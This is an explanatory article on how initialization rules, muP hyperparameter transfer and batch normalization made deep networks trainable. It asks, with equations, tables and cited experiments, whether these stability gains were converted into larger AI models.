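# Residual connections, normalization and initialization: how training-stability techniques were turned into larger AI models

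## Why deep networks failed to train, and how to tell whether a fix was spent on scale

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through a sequence of many simple steps, called layers. For decades, adding layers made these networks very hard to train. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, wrote that nobody appeared to have trained a deep network successfully before 2006. In 2014, state-of-the-art networks still had 20 to 30 layers. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, has 375 billion adjustable numbers.

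Several techniques made deep networks trainable by improving training stability, which means that a training run keeps lowering its error without breaking down, stalling or needing intervention. Initialization rules set a network's starting values. Normalization layers rescale the numbers inside the network to a fixed spread, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Engineers also developed ways to handle sudden jumps in error during large runs. The history of these techniques bears on a wider claim about AI safety, that when research makes AI development more reliable, developers use the gain to build larger systems instead of keeping it as a margin of safety.

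### How a network trains

Each layer has a table of adjustable numbers called weights. The layer multiplies its inputs by these weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The results, called activations, are the next layer's inputs. After the last layer, a loss function compares the output with the right answer and returns a single number, the loss, which is large when the output is badly wrong.

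Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Each training step then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by working back from the loss through the layers. At each layer, it multiplies the sensitivity found so far by that layer's derivative.

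Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers and predicts the next token. Each transformer block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer computes a raw score, or logit, for pairs of tokens, and the softmax function turns these logits into weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. A small feedforward network then processes each token separately. Residual connections add each sublayer's output to its input, so the numbers for each token form a running sum from the first layer to the last, called the residual stream. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes a whole block as $x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$ and says models usually have between 6 and about 100 layers. At the end, another softmax turns the output logits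 into probabilities for the next token.

### Why depth is hard

Take the simplest possible deep network, with one number per layer, so that layer $\ell$ computes $h_\ell = f(w_\ell h_{\ell-1})$. The chain rule of calculus gives the sensitivity of the loss to the input of an $n$-layer network:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n} \prod_{\ell=1}^{n} w_\ell \, f'(w_\ell h_{\ell-1})$$

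Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor per layer. If each factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the gradient remains after a hundred layers, and the earliest weights barely move. If each factor is 1.1, the gradient grows about 14,000-fold, and a single update can move the weights far from useful values. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. The more layers a network has, the closer the average factor must be to 1. To keep the product between 0.1 and 10, the average factor can be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.26 with ten layers, but must be between 0.977 and 1.023 with a hundred. In a real network each factor is a matrix, which can shrink the gradient in some directions and stretch it in others. Activations pass through a similar product on the forward pass.

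In his 1991 diploma thesis, Sepp Hochreiter worked out why gradients vanish in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer to every item in a sequence, so that a long sequence acts like a deep network. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, his later account of the analysis, shows why larger weights and a higher learning rate don't solve the problem. The logistic sigmoid, a standard nonlinear function at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so with any weight below 4, the training signal is multiplied by a factor below 1 at each step. Much larger weights push the sigmoid onto its flat ends, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate enlarges the signals from recent and distant steps equally, so their ratio doesn't change.

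Hochreiter's tables show that the problem appeared even over a few steps. One conventional algorithm, asked to remember a symbol across 4 steps, succeeded in up to 78% of trials. Across 10 steps it never succeeded, even after five million training sequences. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed Long Short-Term Memory to hold the backward signal constant inside special units. It solved the task across 100 steps in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences.

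Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reached the same diagnosis by asking what a network needs in order to store one bit of information despite noise. They tested a single neuron that fed its output back to itself. The first three inputs carried the information and the rest were random. Training became very unlikely to succeed when the noise was strong or the starting weight small, and extremely difficult as the sequences lengthened. They proved that a stored bit resists noise when each step shrinks small disturbances, but that the same shrinking drives the gradient towards zero exponentially. Within their framework, a network therefore cannot both store information robustly and train efficiently by gradient descent.

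Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with many units. They derived that the gradient vanishes whenever the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix, roughly its strongest stretching factor, is below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function (1 for tanh, 0.25 for the sigmoid). A value above $1/\gamma$ is necessary for the gradient to explode but does not guarantee it. For explosions they proposed gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its length passes a threshold. Clipping limits the damage from an oversized step but does not restore a gradient that has already vanished.

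An ordinary feedforward network has different weights in each layer, so its designer can try to set every layer's factor near 1 before training begins. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio found that with the standard starting weights, the variance of the activations fell to about half its value from one layer to the next. With their own initialization rule, it fell to about 0.8 of its value. If those ratios held at every layer, five layers would leave 3% of the variance with the standard weights and 33% with their rule.

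### Failures that look alike and are not

Vanishing and exploding signals can usually be detected at the start of a training run, because the loss doesn't change or the numbers overflow. A network can avoid both problems and still have a higher training error when more layers are added. Image researchers encountered this problem shortly before residual connections removed it.

Large language models more often fail in the middle of a run that was going well. In a divergence, the loss rises and does not recover. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) counted a run as diverged when its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps (a nat is a unit of log-probability). They trained models of roughly 0.5 to 5 billion parameters on text with random tokens mixed in. Of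 four runs with the same 1.3-billion-parameter design and the same share of noise, differing only in the random seed, two diverged, one had a jump in loss and recovered, and one stayed stable. The team therefore repeated each setting with 20 seeds, which would be too expensive for a flagship model.

Depth destabilized these models more than size did. Widening a ten-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters changed the divergence rate only a little. Increasing the number of layers from 5 to 35 at a fixed width raised it substantially, although the parameter count grew only from 1.1 to 2.5 billion. This was a stress test, and none of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any size. The result is still a reason to count layers as well as parameters when assessing what a stability technique made possible.

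A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss that may or may not recover by itself. Spikes kept appearing late in the training of *K2-Horizon*. In its 32-billion-parameter model, only 52% of them occurred in the first 40% of the run, whereas the vast majority did in *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model of similar design. The K2-V2 engineers returned to a saved copy of the model only after wide, malignant spikes. Their published loss curve omits the stretches of training they discarded this way, though a separate chart counts the spikes in them. Readers who see only a smooth final curve can easily underestimate how unstable a run was.

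The line between a loss spike and a divergence is not always clear in practice. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a family of chemistry models, MIST, whose loss jumped and did not come back down unless someone intervened. It also reports no such jumps in models with fewer than 10 layers, and apparently more of them as depth increased. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes the event that triggers a spike from the underlying instability that makes a model vulnerable to one. Skipping a bad batch of data may remove the trigger without fixing the instability.

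### Stable training and reliable behaviour

When engineers call a run stable, they are describing the loss during training. Behavioural reliability is a different property, which means that the finished model does what it is meant to do in use. Farid makes a useful distinction between training, which changes the weights, and generation, which runs with the weights frozen. Loss spikes happen during training, while repetition loops, in which a model produces the same words again and again, happen during generation. Farid studies these loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose training finished years ago. In the larger models he tested, the same kind of loop was harder to break by adding randomness.

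There is some direct evidence that a model can perform well despite a rough loss curve. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) compared 84 small language models trained on data in various orders. The model that performed best on benchmarks had worse loss spikes than several weaker models, and across the whole set, unstable training was not significantly associated with smaller benchmark gains. This evidence is thin because the models were small, the ordering of the data may itself have caused jumps in the loss, and benchmarks measure only part of how a model behaves in use.

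### Slack, and four questions to ask of a technique

Slack is the margin between what a system can tolerate and what its users demand of it. If a design trains reliably at a learning rate of 0.4 and its engineers use 0.1, they have slack. They can keep it and expect fewer failed runs, or use it to scale up by training a model with more parameters, layers, data or computing power than was workable before. Theories of how people use up safety gains predict that such margins tend to disappear, but whether this happened with a particular technique is a matter of history, and four questions help to settle it.

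1. Did a larger run fail without the technique? The best evidence is a comparison that changes nothing else and repeats each setting with several seeds. A successful model that happened to include the technique is much weaker evidence.
2. Who first trained something larger with it, and how soon? A short gap makes conversion into scale more plausible. A long one suggests that hardware, data or money was the real limit.
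3. What else did developers spend the gain on? They may have wanted faster or cheaper training, higher learning rates, or research that needs less careful tuning.
4. Was a substitute available? If another method would have done the same job, the technique deserves less of the credit for the larger model. There is often a crude substitute. The MIST developers could prevent their loss jumps by cutting the learning rate sharply, at the price of slower training and a higher final loss.

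*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) provides material for three of the four. Batch normalization rescales activations using their average and spread across a batch of training examples. De and Smith, both at DeepMind, trained residual networks with and without it to classify small photographs. They also tried SkipInit, a one-line change that multiplies the output of each residual branch by an adjustable number starting at zero, so each block at first passes its input through unchanged.

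| Layers | Batch normalization | No normalization, multiplier starts at 1 | SkipInit, multiplier starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 94.7% | did not train | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | did not train | 94.3% |

The percentages are accuracies on test images. Normalization was helpful but not necessary at 16 layers, while at 100 layers the plain network did not train at any learning rate De and Smith tried. Deeper networks therefore did need help, though not necessarily from batch normalization. But SkipInit, the alternative, arrived five years after batch normalization, so engineers choosing a design before then could not use it. De and Smith also found that higher learning rates helped only with large batches, which matter mainly to people who want to finish training sooner by spreading the work over many processors. Because these experiments were run afterwards,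 we need the record of what people built to establish when the first larger model appeared.

In the table, the normalized network was no more accurate with 1,000 layers than with 100, so a larger model is not always more capable. Capability is also only part of risk. Counting layers, parameters, training tokens or computing operations is enough to show that a model is larger, but showing that it is riskier requires tests for capabilities that could cause serious harm, some knowledge of who can use it and under what safeguards, and records of misuse and accidents. A bigger model may follow its instructions more faithfully than the one it replaced, and a smaller model with better training data and access to outside tools may be more dangerous than a larger one. A technique can therefore lead to a much bigger model within months without it being clear whether that model could do any harm its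 predecessor could not.

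## Initialization: choosing the scale of the starting weights

Engineers draw a network's starting weights at random. If every weight in a layer started at the same value, all the layer's units would compute the same thing and receive the same correction at each training step, so a thousand units could do no more than one. Random weights avoid this problem, and how large they should be depends mainly on how many inputs each unit adds up.

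### The variance rule

Take a single unit with $n$ inputs (engineers call $n$ the fan-in). Before the nonlinear function, it computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose the weights are independent draws with mean zero and have nothing to do with the inputs. Each product $w_i x_i$ then has mean zero and variance $\mathrm{Var}[w]\,E[x^2]$. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

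$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = n \,\mathrm{Var}[w]\, E[x^2]$$

The last factor is the mean square of the inputs, which equals their variance only if they average zero.

To get from one layer to the next, we also need to know what the nonlinear function does to $y$. Glorot and Bengio treated tanh as a straight line of slope 1, which is a good approximation near zero. The next layer's inputs then have mean square $\mathrm{Var}[y]$, and the signal keeps its size if $n\,\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1$. The same calculation on the backward pass gives the same condition, except that $n$ now counts the units the layer feeds into. Both conditions can hold only if neighbouring layers are equally wide, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

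$$\mathrm{Var}[w] = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

The common practice at the time was to draw weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. That gives a variance of $1/(3n)$, a third of what the condition requires. (The ratio of about one half that they measured is an average of the layer's stretching factors, a related but milder gauge.)

They tested the rule on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On artificial images of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, the rule reduced the tanh network's test error from 27.15% to 15.60%. On handwritten digits, the error only fell from 1.76% to 1.64%. With softsign, a function like tanh that flattens out more gradually, the rule hardly changed the error on the shapes task, which was 16.27% without it and 16.06% with it. In these 2010 results, switching from tanh to softsign therefore reduced the error on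 shapes almost as much as the rule did.

### Thirty layers of ReLU

Image researchers soon moved to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, y)$. It isn't close to a straight line around zero. If $y$ is spread symmetrically about zero, ReLU wipes out half of the values and leaves the other half alone, so the mean square of its output is half the variance of $y$. Putting this into the variance rule gives

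$$E[x_{\ell+1}^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n \,\mathrm{Var}[w]\, E[x_\ell^2]$$

The signal now keeps its size if $\mathrm{Var}[w] = 2/n$, a rule that He, Zhang and colleagues derived at Microsoft Research in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). For a unit with $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, this gives the weights a standard deviation of 0.045. The older rule gives a variance of $1/n$ when layers have equal width, and so a standard deviation of 0.032.

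The difference between $1/n$ and $2/n$ compounds with depth. With $1/n$, each ReLU layer halves the mean square of the signal. After 30 layers, it has fallen to $(1/2)^{30}$, or about one billionth, of its original value, and a typical activation has shrunk by a factor of about 33,000. The gradient shrinks in the same way during backpropagation. With $2/n$, the mean square stays the same from layer to layer.

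Kaiming He and colleagues compared the two rules on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. With 22 layers both networks trained, although the $2/n$ network began to improve sooner. With 30 layers the $2/n$ network trained, but the $1/n$ network stalled completely, with vanishing gradients. They plotted only one curve for each rule, but the result matches the arithmetic. Under the $1/n$ rule, a typical activation shrinks about 2,000-fold over 22 layers, and the network could evidently still train.

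The 30-layer network's first guess was still wrong on more images than that of a 14-layer network of similar design, 38.56% against 33.82%. Adding three to nine layers to one of the team's large models also raised its training error, at least over the first 20 passes through the data, after which they stopped training. They then made their networks wider instead of deeper. Their best model had 22 layers and needed 2.3 times the arithmetic of a narrower 22-layer version. A combination of six models left the right label out of its top five guesses on 4.94% of test images, slightly below the 5.1% that other researchers had reported for a trained human annotator.

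### Ten thousand layers

The variance rule controls only the average size of a signal. A layer of independent random weights stretches the signal in some directions and shrinks it in others. Multiplying many such layers together widens the spread between directions, even if the average stays at 1.

Orthogonal initialization removes this spread. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The product of a thousand orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli and to later work by Pennington and others. This research concluded that networks train most efficiently when the whole chain of layers stretches every direction about equally, which orthogonal starting weights can achieve,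 unlike independent Gaussian ones. The result also depends on the nonlinear function, so Xiao and colleagues used tanh and kept its inputs small enough to stay on the nearly straight part of the curve.

Researchers at Google Brain extended orthogonal initialization to convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across an image. Making the filters orthogonal was enough for very deep networks to fit their training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images fell as depth grew. According to their theory, the starting filters blurred neighbouring positions together a little at each layer, until only spatially uniform patterns got through. They therefore set each filter's starting weights to zero everywhere except at its centre.

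Researchers used orthogonal starting weights to train plain networks of up to 10,000 layers, without residual connections or normalization. The deepest reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and needed no more passes through the data than a network of 1,250 layers. A comparison on digits using a 4,000-layer network shows the effect of orthogonality most clearly. The network reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps with orthogonal weights, but was still below 60% after 90,000 steps with carefully scaled Gaussian weights.

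No product seems to have come of these very deep networks. Farid gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers for language models, which is far fewer. The extra layers probably brought no benefit. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on new images levelled off somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. Depth also used computation that could have been put to better use. To keep the computation manageable, they had to shrink the images in the first few layers, and a network of just 50 layers that skipped this step scored 89.90% on CIFAR-10. By 2018, residual connections and batch normalization already made it possible to train networks of a hundred layers. Xiao and colleagues suspected that these techniques do more than make training possible, and help to define a better kind of model.

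### What developers did with the initialization rules

The 30-layer comparison is good evidence that a larger network failed without the right starting scale, because only the initialization changed. Finding a larger model that could not have been trained without the rule is much harder. He and colleagues introduced the rule and trained their wide network in the same paper, so there was no delay between the two, but that network had 22 layers, a depth at which the older rule also worked.

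The main benefit of the new rule was simpler training. The VGG team had trained its deep image networks in stages, first training a network with eight convolutional layers and then using its weights to initialize deeper ones. With the new rule, a single run from random weights was enough. Kaiming He and colleagues reached a top-five error of 6.51%, compared with 7.1% for VGG's 19-layer network, and attributed most of the improvement to this simpler procedure.

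VGG's staged training also worked as a substitute for careful initialization, though it was slow. Other groups attached extra classifiers to the middle layers so that the gradient passed through fewer layers. Earlier, researchers had pretrained networks on unlabelled data, but this step became less important for reasons other than better initialization. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that ReLU networks could reach their best results without it when they had plenty of labelled examples. Overall, the case that initialization rules led to larger models is weak. The rules solved a training problem that appeared at around 30 layers, when image researchers had not yet found a way to benefit from greater depth.

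Good initialization also does not guarantee that training will go well. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in transformers, correcting the signal at initialization recovers only part of what normalization layers provide. Training changes the weights from the first step, and from then on the assumption that they are independent of their inputs is false.

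### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

The same broken assumption causes trouble when engineers scale a model up and have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training itself does not adjust. Engineers find good values by training the model many times with different ones, but this is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. They can instead tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one. *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) looked for a way to make this reliable. A longer version of the paper, *Tensor Programs V* (2022), shows how badly plain copying can fail. In a simple image classifier with the usual initialization, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 units. The narrow network's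 best rate gave very poor results in the wide one or made it diverge.

When you add up $n$ random numbers with mean zero, the total grows like $\sqrt{n}$ because the positive and negative ones mostly cancel. The variance rule depends on this cancellation. But gradient descent moves weights in directions that match their inputs, so the terms these updates add tend to share a sign, and their total grows like $n$.

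*Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with a network that has one hidden layer of width $n$ and no nonlinear function, $f(x) = V^\top U x$, where $x$ is a single number and $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. Under the usual rules, the entries of $U$ start with variance 1 and those of $V$ with variance $1/n$, which gives the output a reasonable size. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes $V$ to $V + \theta U$ and $U$ to $U + \theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The output becomes

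$$f(x) = \left[(1+\theta^2)\,V^\top U + \theta\,(U^\top U + V^\top V)\right]x$$

The term $U^\top U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$, the width of the network. A step that moves the output by a sensible amount at width 256 therefore moves it 32 times as far at width 8,192. Lowering the learning rate everywhere is a poor remedy, because the vectors that represent each word at the input of a transformer don't have this problem and would hardly learn at a much lower rate.

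The solution is to scale each group of weights separately. Yang and Hu had shown how in an earlier paper. They called the scheme maximal update parametrization, or muP, because every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up. In the example, $V$ starts with variance $1/n^2$ and has learning rate $1/n$, while $U$ has learning rate $n$. The troublesome term is then $\theta\, U^\top U / n$, which is about $\theta$ at any width.

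For a transformer trained with Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the rules are as follows.

| Weights | Starting variance, usual | Starting variance, muP | Learning rate, usual | Learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | constant | proportional to 1/fan-in |
| Output | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² | constant | proportional to 1/fan-in |

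Under muP, if the width goes from 256 to 4,096, the hidden and output learning rates fall 16-fold and the input rate stays the same. The output weights start with a variance 256 times smaller, compared with 16 times smaller under the usual rule. muP also divides attention logits by the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of its square root as in the standard transformer, because training makes those vectors correlated.

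### The GPT-3 experiment

Five of the ten people who wrote the paper, including Yang, were at Microsoft. The other five, Igor Babuschkin, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi, Nick Ryder and Jakub Pachocki, were at OpenAI, and Ryder had also helped write the GPT-3 paper. They tried muP on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They first reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a model of about 40 million parameters. They then tried random combinations of settings on the small model and copied the best one to the full-size model. The search used 7% as much compute as the final training run.

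The resulting model did about as well across the tests as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which asks for a sensible ending to a short passage, it scored 72.0% without examples, compared with 67.4% for the original 6.7-billion-parameter model and 70.9% for the 13-billion one. But on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 74.7% when given examples, below the original 6.7-billion model's 79.1%.

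It is unclear how much of the gain came from muP. The team retrained GPT-3 with its original settings for comparison, but by mistake gave it a different way of encoding word positions from the muP model. The team had used muP to find good settings for a large model, but muP did not keep training stable. The run kept diverging because of numerical problems, so the team switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but needs more compute. They did not have the compute to repeat the comparison run in 32-bit.

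The smaller experiments are cleaner tests of muP. On BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, settings copied from a 13-million-parameter model without muP made training diverge. With muP, the copied settings gave a lower test loss (1.683) than a well-tuned published version (1.731). The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the settings it found were also used for a smaller BERT model.

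### Depth, and transformers that normalize their weights

muP is a theory of width. Changing the depth worked less well in *Tensor Programs V*: the best starting scale didn't carry over reliably, and in post-norm transformers, which normalize after each residual addition, transfer across depth failed. Later researchers multiplied each block's contribution to the residual stream by a factor that shrinks with the number of layers, $L$:

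$$h^{\ell+1} = h^\ell + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h^\ell)$$

Researchers disagree about the right value of $\alpha$, and Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) review the dispute in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*. Without something like post-norm, $\alpha$ has to lie between ½ and 1, or the signal blows up or becomes trivial in very deep networks. In 2024, Yang and others argued for ½ because it lets layers learn a greater variety of features. CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets $\alpha$ to 1, so quadrupling the number of layers cuts each block's contribution to a quarter. Dey and colleagues found that the learning rate carried over between depths with 1 but not with ½. They argued that for any value below 1, each layer of a very deep network ends up behaving like a linear function of its weights, and so loses much of what it could learn. Mlodozeniec and colleagues,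 however, found that settings carried over with both values. Shigida and colleagues conclude that no one disputes that settings transfer when $\alpha$ is 1, but that the other questions about its value remain unsettled.

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, which Loshchilov and colleagues published in 2025, rescales the vectors in its weight matrices to length 1 before every training step. The starting variance of those matrices, which Glorot, Bengio and He worked out how to choose, therefore makes no difference. The learning rate still has to change with model size, and Shigida and colleagues, at Meta and Princeton, found that nGPT's original settings did not transfer between models of different widths.

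muP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to width because it assumes that the updated weights line up fully with their inputs. Shigida and colleagues also found that the two line up only partly in nGPT, so they divided the rate by the ¾ power of width instead. A model 16 times wider therefore gets an eighth of the learning rate rather than a sixteenth. For longer training, they divided the rate by the cube root of the number of training tokens, which halves it when that number grows eightfold. With these changes, in 12-layer models trained on about 21 billion tokens, the best learning rate stayed almost the same across widths, and the final loss was no worse than that of a well-tuned nGPT.

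### What muP was for

The BERT experiment shows that large runs failed when engineers copied settings from small ones, but it does not show that large models needed muP. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters without it, and the muP model that the team compared with them had 6.7 billion parameters. The team did train much wider transformers, of up to 32,768 units, but these had only four layers and were meant to stress-test whether widening a model under muP always helps. At that point, muP had reduced the compute needed for tuning and, if the comparison can be trusted, produced a model that performed like one twice its size. A developer could use those gains to train a smaller model instead of a larger one.

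Microsoft Research's *µTransfer*, which announced muP in March 2022, presented it as a way to speed up research on enormous networks such as GPT-3 and "potentially larger successors". That stated purpose distinguishes muP from the initialization rules, though it doesn't prove that a larger model followed. muP's benefit grows with the gap in size between the model you tune and the model you train, so a lab that never trains anything large has little reason to use it.

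Instead of using muP, engineers could guess the hyperparameters or tune the large model directly, which costs much more. By 2024 they also had other ways of scaling the learning rate. Shigida and colleagues cite a large study by Everett and others, who questioned muP's assumptions about alignment and found a different scheme that did at least as well, so muP may be replaceable. Developers kept the practice of choosing a large model's hyperparameters by tuning a small one, which makes the expensive training run less risky.

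## Batch normalization in image networks

An initialization rule sets the scale of a network's signals before the first training step, but the scale drifts as training changes the weights. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) built rescaling into the network so that it happens at every step. Both worked at Google, and they tested the method on a version of Inception, the company's image classifier.

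### The algorithm

Engineers usually train image networks on small batches of examples and use each batch's average gradient as an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. Suppose one unit produces the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ on the $m$ examples in a batch. A batch normalization layer does four things with them:

1. It computes their mean, $\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i$.
2. It computes their variance, $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2$.
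3. It normalizes each value, $\hat{x}_i = (x_i - \mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. It rescales and shifts the result, $y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$.

A batch containing the values 3, 9, 11 and 17 has a mean of 10, so the values differ from the mean by −7, −1, 1 and 7. The squares of these differences average 25, so the standard deviation is 5. Dividing the differences by 5 gives the normalized values −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With a gain $\gamma$ of 2 and a shift $\beta$ of 1, the layer outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. If all four inputs were ten times larger, the outputs would be the same.

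Gradient descent learns the gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ along with the weights. Without the gain and shift, normalization would limit what the network can compute, for example by keeping most inputs to a sigmoid on the nearly straight part of its curve. Setting $\gamma = \sigma$ and $\beta = \mu$ restores the original values, so training can undo the normalization wherever that lowers the loss.

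Ioffe and Szegedy placed the batch normalization layer just before the nonlinear function. In convolutional networks, they averaged over every position in every image in the batch, so a batch of 32 images with a 28-by-28 grid of positions gives 25,088 values for each mean.

Backpropagation has to include the dependence of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the weights. Otherwise, a gradient step can raise a constant term that the layer adds to every $x_i$, and subtracting the mean cancels the change. The loss stays the same, so the next step raises the constant again, and it keeps growing indefinitely. In Ioffe and Szegedy's early experiments, models diverged when the normalization was computed outside the gradient step.

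A trained classifier should give the same answer for a photograph regardless of which others are in the batch. At test time, the layer therefore uses a fixed mean and variance, which Ioffe and Szegedy obtained by averaging over many training batches. Running averages collected during training also work, and they let engineers test a model before training ends. With the mean and variance fixed, the layer amounts to one multiplication and one addition per activation.

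### The ImageNet result

Ioffe and Szegedy trained a 13.6-million-parameter Inception network on ImageNet in batches of 32, with and without batch normalization. They counted the training steps each version needed to reach the best accuracy of the network without batch normalization.

| Network | Starting learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
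| Batch normalization added | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization and other changes, 5 times the rate | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Batch normalization and other changes, 30 times the rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Inception's weights grew until they overflowed when it was trained without batch normalization at five times its usual learning rate. Batch normalization also allowed Inception to train with sigmoids instead of ReLUs. That version reached 69.8% accuracy, whereas the sigmoid network without batch normalization never did better than guessing.

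Ioffe and Szegedy's headline figure was a 14-fold reduction in training steps, but batch normalization alone reduced them by a factor of 2.3. The faster versions also used higher learning rates that fell six times faster, no dropout (randomly switching off units to prevent overfitting), a weaker penalty on large weights, and less distortion of the training images. Shuffling the images more thoroughly added about one percentage point of accuracy. Batch normalization made several of these changes possible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

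A combination of six batch-normalized networks had a top-five error of 4.82% on the test images, only slightly below the 4.94% that Kaiming He's group had reached without batch normalization.

### Why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization reduces "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of later layers' inputs as training changes the earlier layers. The later layers have to keep readjusting to this shift. As evidence, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and showed that the inputs to a typical sigmoid varied much less over training with batch normalization than without it.

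In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each batch normalization layer, changing the noise's mean and spread at every step. This network's activations were less steady than those in a plain network without normalization, but it still trained much better than the plain network and almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. Shifting inputs can therefore seriously harm a network without normalization, but steady inputs can't be why the normalized network trains so well.

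The MIT team also measured the shift in a way more relevant to training, as the change in a layer's gradient when the layers before it are updated. Batch normalization often increased this change. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, the gradient hardly changed without batch normalization. With it, the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained better.

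Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and a large step is safe only if the slope stays similar along the way. Santurkar and colleagues moved along the gradient and measured how much it changed. The change was nearly a hundred times smaller with batch normalization, especially early in training. They also proved a bound for a single layer. If $y$ is the list of one unit's outputs across the batch, $L$ the loss without normalization and $\hat{L}$ the loss with it, then

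$$\|\nabla_y \hat{L}\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|\nabla_y L\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, \nabla_y L\rangle^2 - \tfrac{1}{m}\langle \nabla_y L, \hat{y}\rangle^2\right)$$

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would move all the outputs equally or stretch them away from their mean. Normalization undoes both changes, so these terms drop out. The factor in front shrinks the gradient further when $\sigma$ is larger than $\gamma$, and Santurkar and colleagues found that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice. The bound treats the gain and shift as constants and covers only one layer at one training step, so the argument about whole networks depends on the measurements.

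Other ways of rescaling worked about as well. Santurkar and colleagues subtracted the mean and then divided by, for example, the average or largest absolute value, which does not control the variance. These versions also smoothed the loss surface and sped up training.

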